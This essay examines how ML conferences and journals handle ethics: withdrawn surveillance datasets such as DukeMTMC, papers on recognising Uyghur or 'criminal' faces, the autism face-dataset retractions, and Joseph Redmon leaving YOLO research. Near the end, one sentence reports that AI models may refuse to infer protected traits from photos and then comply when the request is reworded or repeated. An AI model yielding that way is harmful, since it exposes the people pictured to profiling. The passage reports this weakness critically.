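In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, began requiring authors to include a "broader impact" statement. Under the rule, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, authors had to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society, and NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The debate over this requirement prompted Joseph Redmon to say that he had stopped doing vision research.

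The separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) presented as a way to cover more aspects of responsible research and make them part of writing a paper. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "n/a" and point to the relevant part of the paper (NeurIPS, 2022). The checklist is still compulsory. NeurIPS's handbook for authors and reviewers (2026) no longer requires a section on broader impacts, but authors should still consider possible harms. NeurIPS also tells reviewers of dataset papers that answering "no" is typically not a reason for rejection.

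This is mild erosion, because authors may now leave out a discussion that the 2020 call required. Other NeurIPS rules became stricter. The conference adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. Under its current version, researchers should no longer use a dataset that its creators have taken down, "unless it is for the purposes of audit or critical assessment". That exception partly addresses Crawford and Paglen's worry about disappearing datasets, though an auditor would still have to find a copy.

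The NeurIPS code is less strict about surveillance than about weapons. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but it has no such ban on research whose primary goal is surveillance. Under the code, researchers should check local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and nobody should use surveillance to predict race, sexuality or other protected characteristics, or to endanger people's well-being. NeurIPS also "strongly discourages" work that could be used to deny people their privacy.

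NeurIPS's rules allow it to revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' employers and impose sanctions at future conferences. But in its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. The main program committee alone decides whether to accept a paper, and it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. After past rejections of this kind, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

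### Two papers that used DukeMTMC

A submission in the first year of ethics review at NeurIPS also tested whether a conference would act against the use of withdrawn data. *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020), by Yixiao Ge and four co-authors, proposed a way to adapt a re-identification system to new images without labelling them, and relied heavily on DukeMTMC. In a review that NeurIPS published, one reviewer suggested removing the DukeMTMC results because Duke had withdrawn the data, but regretted that this would make the paper "a bit weaker".

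According to the area chair's summary in NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020), an ethics panel examined the submission and recommended that no accepted NeurIPS paper use the DukeMTMC dataset. Reviewers who had favoured accepting the paper then lowered their scores to just below the acceptance threshold. The researchers replied that they needed the dataset for comparison because papers at CVPR 2020 had used it. One ethics reviewer had already rejected this kind of argument: "The fact that others use the dataset uncritically does not make it appropriate."

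The area chair thought it unfair to reject the paper over the dataset alone, since the takedown was fairly recent, and accepted it on three conditions. The authors had to remove every DukeMTMC result, tell readers that the dataset should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other data. The program chairs confirmed the acceptance only after someone had checked the final version. The final version's abstract reports gains on Market-1501 and on MSMT17, another re-identification dataset. A second re-identification paper, *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020), had four favourable reviewers and was accepted on the same conditions, with the acceptance later confirmed.

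In these two cases, the conference enforced the norm against using withdrawn data. Both teams had the data and a professional reason to use it, but neither published its DukeMTMC results at NeurIPS. They complied because the conference made them, rather than voluntarily, and they gave up little because they could use other datasets.

The rulings also did little to limit surveillance research. The ethics reviewers mainly objected that students had been filmed without their consent, and both teams went on to publish better methods for recognising people across cameras. The reviewers' only request about the work's purpose was that it be disclosed. One wanted Ge's team to state more clearly in its impact section that surveillance is the typical goal of re-identification, which suggests that requiring an impact statement had not been enough to make the team say so plainly.

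### How many papers NeurIPS flagged

In 2020, NeurIPS ethics reviewers examined 13 papers. The conference rejected four and conditionally accepted seven. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports the four rejections. In 2021, the organisers began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds. This change probably explains much of the increase between the first two rows below.

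| Main track | Submissions | Papers sent to or flagged for ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | not reported | not reported |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | not reported | not reported |

The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 ethics chairs counted 419 flagged papers that year and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). But the 2023 chairs put the 2022 total at 362, in a table labelled preliminary (NeurIPS, 2023), and did not explain the difference.

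Papers that present new datasets go through a separate track, where problems are more common. Reviewers flagged 81 of these papers in 2022, and the ethics chairs confirmed issues in 31. They considered four cases serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance but left the final decision to the track's own chairs.

Rejections are therefore rare, and the same seems to be true in neighbouring fields. At the 2021 meeting of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), the organisers accepted seven papers subject to ethical conditions and eventually rejected one of them, according to the chapter's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. A low rejection count does not necessarily mean weak enforcement, since conditions can change a paper, as they did with DukeMTMC.

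More worryingly, the flags themselves were unreliable. At NeurIPS 2021, only eight papers received a flag from more than one reviewer. The conference also gave each of 882 submissions to two independent committees that year to test how consistent its decisions were. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the committees did better than chance, but if one committee flagged a paper, the other had about a one in seven chance of flagging it too.

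Ethics reviewers also often disagreed. The percentages Bengio and colleagues report imply that when two ethics reviewers read a paper, both found an issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and only one did in the remaining 26%.

Technical reviewers also missed papers that used withdrawn datasets and papers on biometric surveillance. The program chairs found some of these only by searching the submissions for keywords late in the process. Bengio and colleagues listed DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images among the withdrawn datasets that authors were still using, and recommended that future chairs run keyword searches systematically. The 2022 organisers also searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and gave authors and reviewers a list of withdrawn datasets.

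The overall share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% to 3.77%, which the 2023 chairs saw as an encouraging sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may instead have flagged less because, for the first time, they had to name a specific concern when they flagged a main-track paper. In the previous year, 80 flags had named none.

### CVPR's rules in 2022 and 2026

CVPR added its advice on withdrawn datasets on 8 November 2021, eight days before the submission deadline for the 2022 meeting. The table compares the instructions for that meeting's reviewers (CVPR, 2021) with those for 2026.

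| Matter | CVPR 2022 | CVPR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An author uses a withdrawn dataset | "Very close scrutiny", but not in itself grounds for rejection | Same |
| A reviewer demands a comparison on a withdrawn dataset | A violation, unless the reviewer first consults the program chairs, diversity chairs or ombuds in detail | A violation, with no exception |
| An author leaves out negative societal impact | Not grounds for rejection, since CVPR has no formal policy "(yet)" | Same, including "(yet)" |
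| A reviewer is late or highly irresponsible | No penalty listed | Chairs may reject all of the reviewer's own papers |

The ban on demanding comparisons usefully eases the professional pressure to keep using DukeMTMC, because a reviewer may not punish an author for abstaining. CVPR's 2025 advice to authors still included the exception for consultation, but the organisers dropped it for the 2026 meeting. It is hard to know whether anyone ever used it.

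CVPR's instructions to authors are stricter in tone. Its 2026 guidelines state that DukeMTMC-ReID, a popular set of cropped pedestrian images, "should not be used in CVPR submissions", and the 2024 guidelines had the same wording. But the 2026 guidelines also acknowledge that authors may feel they need a withdrawn dataset, for example when no other fair comparison is possible, and ask them to explain the need in detail. This most likely means that CVPR strongly advises against these datasets and leaves the consequences to the chairs.

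The guidelines also say that when a paper has significant potential for harm, authors "should include a discussion" of it, but reviewers may not reject a paper just because that discussion is missing. CVPR lists harmful surveillance among the possible harms, with examples such as criminal profiling and predicting immigration status from bulk data. Reviewers with significant ethical concerns can flag a paper to an ethics committee, which advises the program chairs. The chairs expect to reject papers on such grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

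The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) has almost identical rules. ECCV says it adapted its 2026 ethics guidelines from earlier CVPR and NeurIPS texts, and it likewise names DukeMTMC-ReID, lists harmful surveillance and refers flagged papers to a committee. Its advice to reviewers on withdrawn datasets matches CVPR's. The promise of a formal policy on societal impact, signaled by the word "(yet)", also appears in the reviewer guidelines of ECCV for 2026 and of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) for 2025. None of the three conferences had made it a requirement by then.

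ECCV adds one rule with a clearer penalty. Its publisher, Springer Nature, requires authors who report studies of human participants or their data to state that an ethics committee approved or exempted the work and that participants gave informed consent. ECCV warns that papers that violate the publisher's policies may be removed from the conference and its proceedings.

### A re-identification paper under both sets of rules

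Suppose a team develops a better way to re-identify pedestrians at night, tests it on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-ReID, and submits a paper to CVPR 2026. The team reports higher accuracy on both datasets but does not mention that Duke withdrew the original data.

CVPR expects authors to justify using a dataset of people, but not to prove that those people consented. If the dataset is already public, CVPR encourages authors to check how the data was collected but does not require it. Reviewers may give a paper credit for discussing surveillance, but may not reject it for failing to do so.

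The outcome then depends on whether a reviewer recognises the problem. A reviewer who does should flag it on the review form and consider whether the authors gave a compelling explanation for their choice and whether they could have used another dataset. CVPR reminds reviewers that authors may not know a dataset has been withdrawn. If the paper is good enough without the DukeMTMC-ReID results, the reviewer can advise the authors to remove them. The authors have a week and one page to respond to all their reviews.

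Three outcomes are plausible. The authors might delete the DukeMTMC-ReID results and publish with Market-1501 alone. They might persuade the chairs that they need DukeMTMC-ReID for a fair comparison, in which case CVPR's rules allow the paper to appear with the results included. Or nobody might notice the dataset, and the paper would appear unchanged. The chairs could also reject the paper over the dataset alone, but they would have to treat the case as exceptional.

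The paper would go through nearly the same process at ECCV 2026. The main difference is the publisher's rule on ethics approval and consent, which the team could not honestly satisfy because the Duke researchers had departed from their approved study. ECCV could in principle remove the paper even after accepting it. But it is unclear whether the rule covers a team that only reuses someone else's images, and ECCV tells reviewers not to penalise papers that omit ethics approval for existing public datasets. The result would probably be the same as at CVPR.

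NeurIPS would be the strictest of the three. Its 2026 code allows withdrawn data only for audits and critical assessment, so a paper could not use it for a new tracking method. Judging by the cases from 2020, the paper would probably have to drop its DukeMTMC-ReID results but could otherwise stand.

A team could avoid most of this scrutiny by using a derivative dataset with a less familiar name. The vision conferences' advice gives DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples, but a reviewer who searched for those names would miss MS1MV3, a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M.

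### Penalties for late reviews

CVPR is much firmer with reviewers who neglect their duties. Under its 2026 rules, reviewers risk having all their papers rejected if they miss the deadline or submit a "highly irresponsible" review, such as a few generic comments or text from a language model. This includes papers whose other co-authors did nothing wrong. The program chairs have discretion, but CVPR has said it will enforce both policies strictly. It also plans to share data on each reviewer's quality and punctuality with the chairs of related conferences.

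ICCV 2025 had made the same threats, and ECCV 2026 repeats them and extends the penalty to irresponsible area chairs. NeurIPS has carried out such a threat. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 11 cases in which the chairs reversed a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. That is more than twice the number of main-track papers that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 combined, although the conference had also more than doubled in size by 2025.

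Reviewing has not always had such strict rules. CVPR's organisers recall that people had come to accept an unofficial grace period after the deadline, and that some reviewers never submitted anything. Within about a year, all three main vision conferences had made timely reviewing a rule with a serious penalty. A large part of the reason is probably that late reviews disrupt the conference itself, whereas the people harmed by a surveillance dataset are mostly outsiders with no say in the conference's rules.

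Another possible explanation is that late reviews are easier to prove. That is a good reason to treat societal impact differently, because nobody can measure a paper's future harm by a deadline. It is a weaker reason for leniency about using withdrawn datasets, since authors normally name their data and a text search will find it.

Outsiders cannot easily check how CVPR applies its dataset rule. The conference promises authors that it will never publish their reviews or responses, so a case like Ge's paper would stay hidden. Outsiders could instead count the accepted papers that still use withdrawn data, but Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's count stopped in 2020, before CVPR wrote the rule.

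### The case for light rules

The vision conferences defend their approach mainly on the grounds that research causes harm indirectly. Most papers propose general methods, such as ways to recognise objects, while ethical problems become visible in finished products. Harm may also result from many papers together, which makes it "difficult to attribute the impact to an individual paper" (CVPR guidelines). This position is reasonable and fits the evidence from patents. Blocking every general method that could be used in surveillance would mean rejecting much of the field.

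Reviewers may also be unqualified to judge these questions. They are mostly engineers, and NeurIPS found that even the people it recruited for their ethics expertise often disagreed. If a rejection depends on which reviewer reads the paper, authors will reasonably see it as unfair. Luccioni and her co-chairs add that laws and ethical standards differ between countries, and that many researchers have no ethics board to consult. They preferred to educate authors about harms and dual use rather than penalise them. Bengio and colleagues similarly called their process "educational, not prohibitive".

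These are good arguments against rejecting papers for their predicted effects on society, but they are much less convincing against a ban on withdrawn datasets. A reviewer can apply a ban on DukeMTMC-ReID without forecasting anything or settling a moral disagreement, because the original dataset's creators have already withdrawn it. A keyword search at submission would also treat all authors alike. The NeurIPS rulings of 2020 suggest that a conference can enforce such a ban without destroying good work or punishing people who did not know about the withdrawal.

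Conferences could also require a discussion of harm without judging its conclusions. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for language-processing conferences, rejects without review any submission that systematically fails to justify its checklist answers or point to the relevant sections. A vision conference could do the same for papers on face recognition or re-identification, whose link to surveillance is clear. Some authors would respond with boilerplate, and Ge's paper suggests that a compulsory statement can leave out an obvious concern. But an ethics reviewer noticed that omission partly because there was a statement to criticise.

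## Journals and papers on recognising Uyghurs and "criminal" faces

Conferences mostly act before a paper is published, but journals can also act years later. An editor can retract a paper, which withdraws the journal's support for its findings, or issue an expression of concern, which is a formal warning to readers, without retracting the paper. From 2019, critics asked publishers to use these powers against research that claimed to infer ethnicity or criminality from faces. They complained of bad science, a lack of consent from the people photographed, and harmful uses of the results. Publishers have acted on the first two complaints, but they did not give harmful use as a reason in any of the notices described below.

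### Three hundred students in Dalian

In August 2018 *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, a journal owned by the academic publisher Wiley, published a study online of how to tell Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart. Four of the five authors worked in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. The researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, according to the news site Coda Story. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, reported in *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* that the students were aged 18 to 22, with 100 from each group, and posed in ideal lighting.

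The authors compared parts of the face to see which best revealed a person's ethnicity. A region containing the eyes, nose and mouth worked best, with 78% accuracy, compared with a third for random guessing among three equal groups. They also reported that the regions they studied were not suitable for general face recognition. They said little about the purpose of the work beyond a possible use in anthropology, but wrote that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". Chinese government foundations paid for the study.

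By 2019, most of China's largest facial recognition startups were selling police software that picked out Uyghurs. Coda Story found no evidence that police or companies had used the paper's results. A method that was right 78% of the time on posed students would also be poorly suited to street cameras.

The paper attracted little notice until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a PhD student, posted its abstract on Twitter. The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, responded that the paper had passed a "stringent editorial process". He acknowledged that people might misuse facial recognition and said that the editors and Wiley did not support such uses.

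In September 2019 Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, and three other scientists asked Wiley to retract the paper. They cited its potential for abuse and its tone in discussing race, according to a New York Times report reposted on the blog chinhdangvu1. The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*, an essay on the ethics of research, stresses that they did not criticise the paper's methods. The request was therefore an unusually clear test of whether a publisher would withdraw a paper because of its likely use.

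Wiley refused in November 2019, replying that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that the field benefited from studying faces other than white ones. Adding more varied faces can make general face recognition fairer, but that is a weak defence of this paper, whose authors had found the facial regions they studied useful only for sorting people by ethnicity.

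### Wiley's expression of concern

Wiley investigated, and in September 2020 it published an *Expression of Concern* (2020) because the authors could not clear up when they had collected their data. They had told the journal it was 2014, but images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 article, and in a 2018 article that gave the collection date as 2012. The paper's first figure also seemed to be identical to one in the 2018 article. The authors had not cited that article or obtained permission to reuse the figure.

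In an August 2021 letter, which IPVM obtained, Curtin University concluded that Liu had not gained the students' informed consent or the required ethics approval. It asked Wiley to retract the paper and remove Curtin's name. By then Liu had resigned, moved to Sun Yat-sen University in China and refused to answer some of the allegations. Curtin told Reuters journalist Kirsty Needham that Liu had done the research informally and without its knowledge. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted*, the university also condemned harmful ethnic profiling with AI, but its finding against Liu rested on consent and ethics approval.

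Wiley promised to review the matter again. In January 2022 it published a short note under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). In the note, Wiley removed Liu's affiliation with Curtin and stated that Curtin did not endorse the research. Wiley left the paper in place and pointed out that the authors had received ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University.

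IPVM also obtained the documents that the authors had sent to Wiley, which show that this approval was weak. The consent form was undated and unsigned, and it did not mention that the researchers would use the students' pictures to identify ethnic groups. The university's approval letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the study to Wiley, so it must also have come after the students posed, and many years after if the photographs really dated from 2010.

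In March 2024 Wiley amended its warning because a third party had supplied new information. The *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) adds a reference to a 2012 master's thesis, whose author thanked the disputed paper's corresponding author for guidance and included at least one similar face image. The amended notice is still based on the collection date and the reused figure, and does not mention surveillance, the students' consent or Curtin's findings. Wiley does not seem to have retracted the paper, more than eight years after it appeared.

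By contrast, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with its own journals, retracted a separate study based on the same database of photographs. According to IPVM, the IEEE gave two reasons: the database no longer existed, and the authors had not answered a question about consent.

### Two papers on "criminal" faces

People tried to recognise criminals by their faces long before computer vision existed, and scientists have long dismissed such attempts as pseudoscience. In November 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang revived the idea in a preprint, which reported that a neural network could tell convicted criminals from other people with almost 90% accuracy. After heavy criticism, they wrote in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) that their only motive had been to learn whether machines could acquire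 humanlike perceptions of faces. They conceded that treating court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal had been "a serious oversight".

*The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) explains how such high scores can arise without any link between faces and crime. In these studies, the "criminal" and "non-criminal" pictures differ in ways unrelated to crime. If one group comes from police photographs and the other from websites, for example, a network can learn to recognise the camera, the lighting or the pose. It will then score well on further pictures from the same two sources and fail on pictures from elsewhere. This objection is scientific and would apply even if nobody wanted to use the software.

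In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". In its press release, the university claimed that the software was 80% accurate "with no racial bias" and was meant to help police prevent crime. One of the researchers, Jonathan Korn, was a former New York police officer. The university took the announcement down after criticism. VentureBeat reported that the university put out an identical one in June, stating in it that the paper would appear in a Springer book series.

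A group of scholars calling itself the Coalition for Critical Technology responded with an open letter to Springer. Its core editors included Chelsea Barabas of MIT, according to the coalition's *Who We Are*. The letter soon had more than 1,000 signatures, and 1,700 academics had signed it by the time the BBC published *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*.

The letter's writers argued that courts and police treat people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, so a model trained on criminal records learns whom the system punishes rather than who commits crimes. In a passage quoted by Legal IT Insider, they also argued that publication by Springer would itself do harm, as a step towards the "legitimation and application of repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research". They wanted Springer to drop the paper and condemn the use of criminal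 justice statistics to predict criminality, and all publishers to refuse similar studies.

Springer announced on 23 June that it would not publish the paper. Two days later it added that the paper had never been accepted. The series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, after peer review, and had told the authors on 22 June. If these dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, which came first. The criticism in May could still have influenced the editor or the reviewers, but Springer kept the details of the review confidential. The letter may only have prompted Springer to make the rejection public. VentureBeat found no response from the company to the letter's wider demands.

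A similar paper had already passed peer review at the *Journal of Big Data*, which also belongs to Springer Nature. Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported in early 2020 that a neural network could separate criminal from non-criminal faces with 97% accuracy. They retracted the paper later that year. *Retraction Note* (Hashemi and Hall, 2020) gives only one reason, which is that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using human biometric data. The notice does not withdraw the 97% figure or comment on whether faces reveal criminality. A reader could conclude that the same experiment would have been acceptable with the committee's approval.

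### Why consent became the usual reason

Moreau's wider campaign shows how much publishers rely on consent. By 2021 he had flagged more than 80 papers from China to almost every major publisher, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. Many were about DNA, not faces. That December the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study of genetic variation among Chinese ethnic groups because its editors doubted the consent process (The Intercept, 2021). In February 2024 another Wiley journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, announced the retraction of 18 papers that Moreau had identified. The stated reason was "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported", as quoted in the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

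Moreau objects to the uses of this research, but he has understandably had the most success when he could point to a problem with consent. Publishers already have rules on consent, and an editor can ask for a form and check its date. An editor who retracts a paper over its likely use has no comparable document and must defend a political judgement to the authors.

The largest recent case involving faces began in 2019, when a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, collected more than 2,900 pictures of children from websites, labelled half of them as autistic, and posted them on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. Researchers used them to train neural networks that were supposed to detect autism from a face. Kaggle removed the dataset by May 2022, but Piosenka put it on Google Drive and other users uploaded copies, much as happened with MS-Celeb-1M.

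In late 2025 Springer Nature searched its publications for the autism dataset and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters (The Transmitter, *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*). It said that nobody could confirm which children were autistic and that the pictures had been gathered without ethics approval or consent. It had retracted all 38 by March 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*). In December 2025 *PLOS One* retracted and removed two more papers that used the dataset (For Better Science, 2026).

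Journals can also retract a paper for poor science alone, without a consent problem. *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* retracted a paper on autism and facial analysis after an expert found the study design inadequate to support its conclusions. The authors disagreed, according to the notice, *Retraction*.

| Face research | What the publisher or authors did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
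| Wiley paper on Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces | Expression of concern in 2020, amended in 2024 | Doubtful collection date, reused figure |
| IEEE study from the same database | Retraction | Database gone, no answer about consent |
| Harrisburg criminality paper | Rejection in 2020 | Confidential |
| *Journal of Big Data* criminality paper | Retraction by the authors in 2020 | No ethics approval |
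| Springer Nature works on autism | 38 retractions, 2025–2026 | Unreliable data, no ethics approval or consent |

In autism research, Springer Nature searched for every publication that had used one dataset, rather than waiting for complaints about individual papers, and warned other publishers. It could search for papers that used DukeMTMC in the same way. Those papers would be harder to retract because the labels in DukeMTMC are not known to be wrong, so the case would rest on consent alone. Springer Nature also planned to remove the text of all but one of the 38 works, leaving only the title, authors and retraction note. This would protect the children but make it harder to study what went wrong.

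### Should publishers judge how research will be used?

One argument against judging papers by their possible uses is that editors cannot predict those uses, especially for the general methods that make up much of computer vision. Another is that science depends on open discussion. Springer Nature made this second argument when Coda Story asked about its support for a Chinese biometrics conference. The conference was held in 2018 in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, during the mass detention of Uyghurs there. A Springer Nature spokesperson called it a platform for "open discussion of, and engagement with, all research".

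Openness also has some practical value for critics. Keyes could draw attention to the ethnicity paper because it was public, and the doubts about its photographs came from comparing it with other published work. Rejecting a paper may also do little to help the people at risk, since companies were already selling Uyghur detectors.

Moreau told IPVM that researchers who call technology neutral are guilty of "moral disengagement". He describes China's police DNA database, biometric records and cameras as parts of one "architecture of social control". On this view, a respected journal that publishes research on sorting Uyghurs by their faces lends credibility to a system of oppression, even if no police officer ever uses the method. Pointing out that the method is inaccurate or that commercial products already exist therefore does not answer him. The disagreement is about whether publication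 amounts to approval. Pedrycz thought a journal could publish a method and disown its misuse, but authors also gain standing from publication, which an editor's disclaimer does not take away.

Moreau goes too far when he suggests that publishers "should block certain types of research from China". A rule based on country would burden Chinese researchers with no connection to policing and would miss the same work done elsewhere. A rule based on the task would be fairer. An editor could see without any forecasting that the Wiley paper was about distinguishing ethnic groups, two of which the Chinese state was repressing. A journal could refuse such work much as NeurIPS refuses research meant to make weapons deadlier.

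Consent rules are a poor substitute for such a policy. In Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* (2020), Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University warned that people in Xinjiang will "agree to anything" to keep their families out of the camps. Rachel Harris of SOAS University of London wanted journals and funders to boycott such collaborations until the camps closed. Springer Nature only asked editors to take extra care where consent might not be free, and Elsevier said it was developing fuller guidelines for facial recognition research. Students in Dalian were not in the same position as detainees in Xinjiang, but they too may have found it hard to refuse a request from their own university.

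Even a journal rule against these tasks would now cover only part of the problem, because people can ask general-purpose AI models to guess things about a person from a photograph. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports that researchers broadly regard inferring protected attributes from appearance as "fundamentally problematic". It also describes refusals as a main but unreliable safeguard in AI models, because a model may refuse a request and then comply when the user rewords or repeats it.

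## A researcher who stopped: Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Conferences and journals judge research after it is done, but researchers can also decline to do it. The best-known refusal in computer vision is Joseph Redmon's. He created the object detector YOLO as a graduate student at the University of Washington, and in February 2020 he said he had stopped vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy.

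### How YOLO works and why its speed mattered

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises in an image and labels it. Before YOLO, leading detectors worked in stages. R-CNN, for example, first proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, then ran a classifier on each. This took more than 40 seconds per image, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would have taken more than 20 minutes.

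*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced these stages with one neural network that processes the whole image in a single pass. The method divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and gives each a confidence score, which should equal the overlap between the predicted box and the true one (the area they share divided by the total area they cover), or zero if there is no object. Each cell also estimates a probability for each of 20 object types, such as person or car, assuming it contains an object. The program multiplies this probability by the box's confidence, so a confidence of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "person" give a score of 0.72. It keeps the box if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

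The standard version of YOLO processed 45 frames per second on one graphics card, with less than 25 milliseconds of delay. It placed boxes less precisely than slower detectors and struggled with small objects in groups. Speed often mattered more than precision, because a car or a drone has to react while the object is still in view, whereas police can analyse recorded footage overnight. Analysing live video means processing 30 or more frames per second, which takes a lot of computing power, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the think tank CSIS. A faster detector lets the same computer process video from more cameras, or lets a smaller computer do the job on the drone itself.

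### How Redmon came to stop

Redmon had already published his doubts in April 2018 in *YOLOv3*, the paper that introduced the third version of YOLO. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) asked, "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" They answered with sarcasm about Google and Facebook harvesting personal data and about the military's record of killing people with new technology. A footnote disclosed that the US Office of Naval Research and Google were paying for the work. Redmon and Farhadi still hoped that most people used computer vision for harmless things such as counting zebras, but they wrote that researchers had a duty to consider possible harm and look for ways to reduce it.

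The blurb for Redmon's TEDx talk, *Computers can see. Now what?* (2018), traces his ethical questions to military interest in using computer vision for drone warfare. According to *Code No Evil*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he said he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help drones track targets. He told the story again in November 2019 on *Training Computers to See*, an episode of the podcast Raw Data.

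Redmon announced his decision to stop in a Twitter discussion about the new NeurIPS requirement for impact statements. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had asked for an example of a paper that somebody should decide not to submit because of its likely effects, and Redmon offered himself as an example. On 20 February 2020 he wrote that he had loved the work, but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. Grosse also argued that predicting social effects was hard and best left to specialists, which Redmon called "a really bad argument".

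Redmon had stopped well before he said so. His publication list has no papers between 2018 and his current project, and according to his website, he left AI research after YOLOv3. By February 2020 he was working in a programming languages lab.

He has since returned to computer vision, on narrower terms, as a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where he works on models that interpret satellite images and other observations of the Earth. *Code No Evil* reports that he saw "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" in computer vision as a whole. His new work better fits the account of his tweets in Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, which connects a similar remark to facial recognition. Satellite analysis is also dual-use, but Redmon can at least choose whom he works with. *OlmoEarth* (2025) thanks early collaborators that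 include the African Wildlife Foundation, Global Mangrove Watch and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

### The versions he did not write

YOLOv4 appeared in April 2020, two months after Redmon's tweet. Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) built it on Darknet, the open-source software Redmon had written for training neural networks, and designed it so that anyone with one ordinary graphics card could train it. They must have started before the tweet, so they were not reacting to his departure.

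| Version | Released | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | 2015–2018 | Redmon and collaborators |
| YOLOv4 | April 2020 | Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao |
| YOLOv5 | June 2020 | Ultralytics, a software company |
| YOLOv6 | 2022 | Meituan, a Chinese delivery company |
| YOLOv7, YOLOv9 | 2022, 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| YOLOv8, YOLO11 | 2023, 2024 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Tsinghua University |
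| YOLOv12 | February 2025 | Tian, Ye and Doermann |
| YOLOv13 | June 2025 | Lei and colleagues |
| YOLO26 | January 2026 | Ultralytics |

Most of these dates and names come from *YOLO26* (Hidayatullah and Tubagus, 2026), which counts 11 versions since 2020. As of November 2026, Ultralytics had also announced YOLO27 but not released it.

Accuracy on COCO, a standard test of object detection, rose from 33.0 out of 100 for YOLOv3 to 43.5 for YOLOv4. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026) gives a preliminary score of 60.4 for the largest YOLO27 model at its usual image size. Some of the changes are especially useful for watching people from a distance or from the air. YOLO26's training method ensures that the network also learns from objects smaller than 8 × 8 pixels, and its developers say that it runs up to 43% faster on computers without a graphics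 card. Better detection of tiny objects also helps farmers count plants, so we can't infer the developers' intentions from these features.

Redmon's refusal applied only to his future work. He and his colleagues had published the code and trained models from the start, and nobody could withdraw what they had released. Ultralytics still supports YOLOv3 for what it calls legacy projects built on his original architecture.

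### Evidence of military and surveillance use

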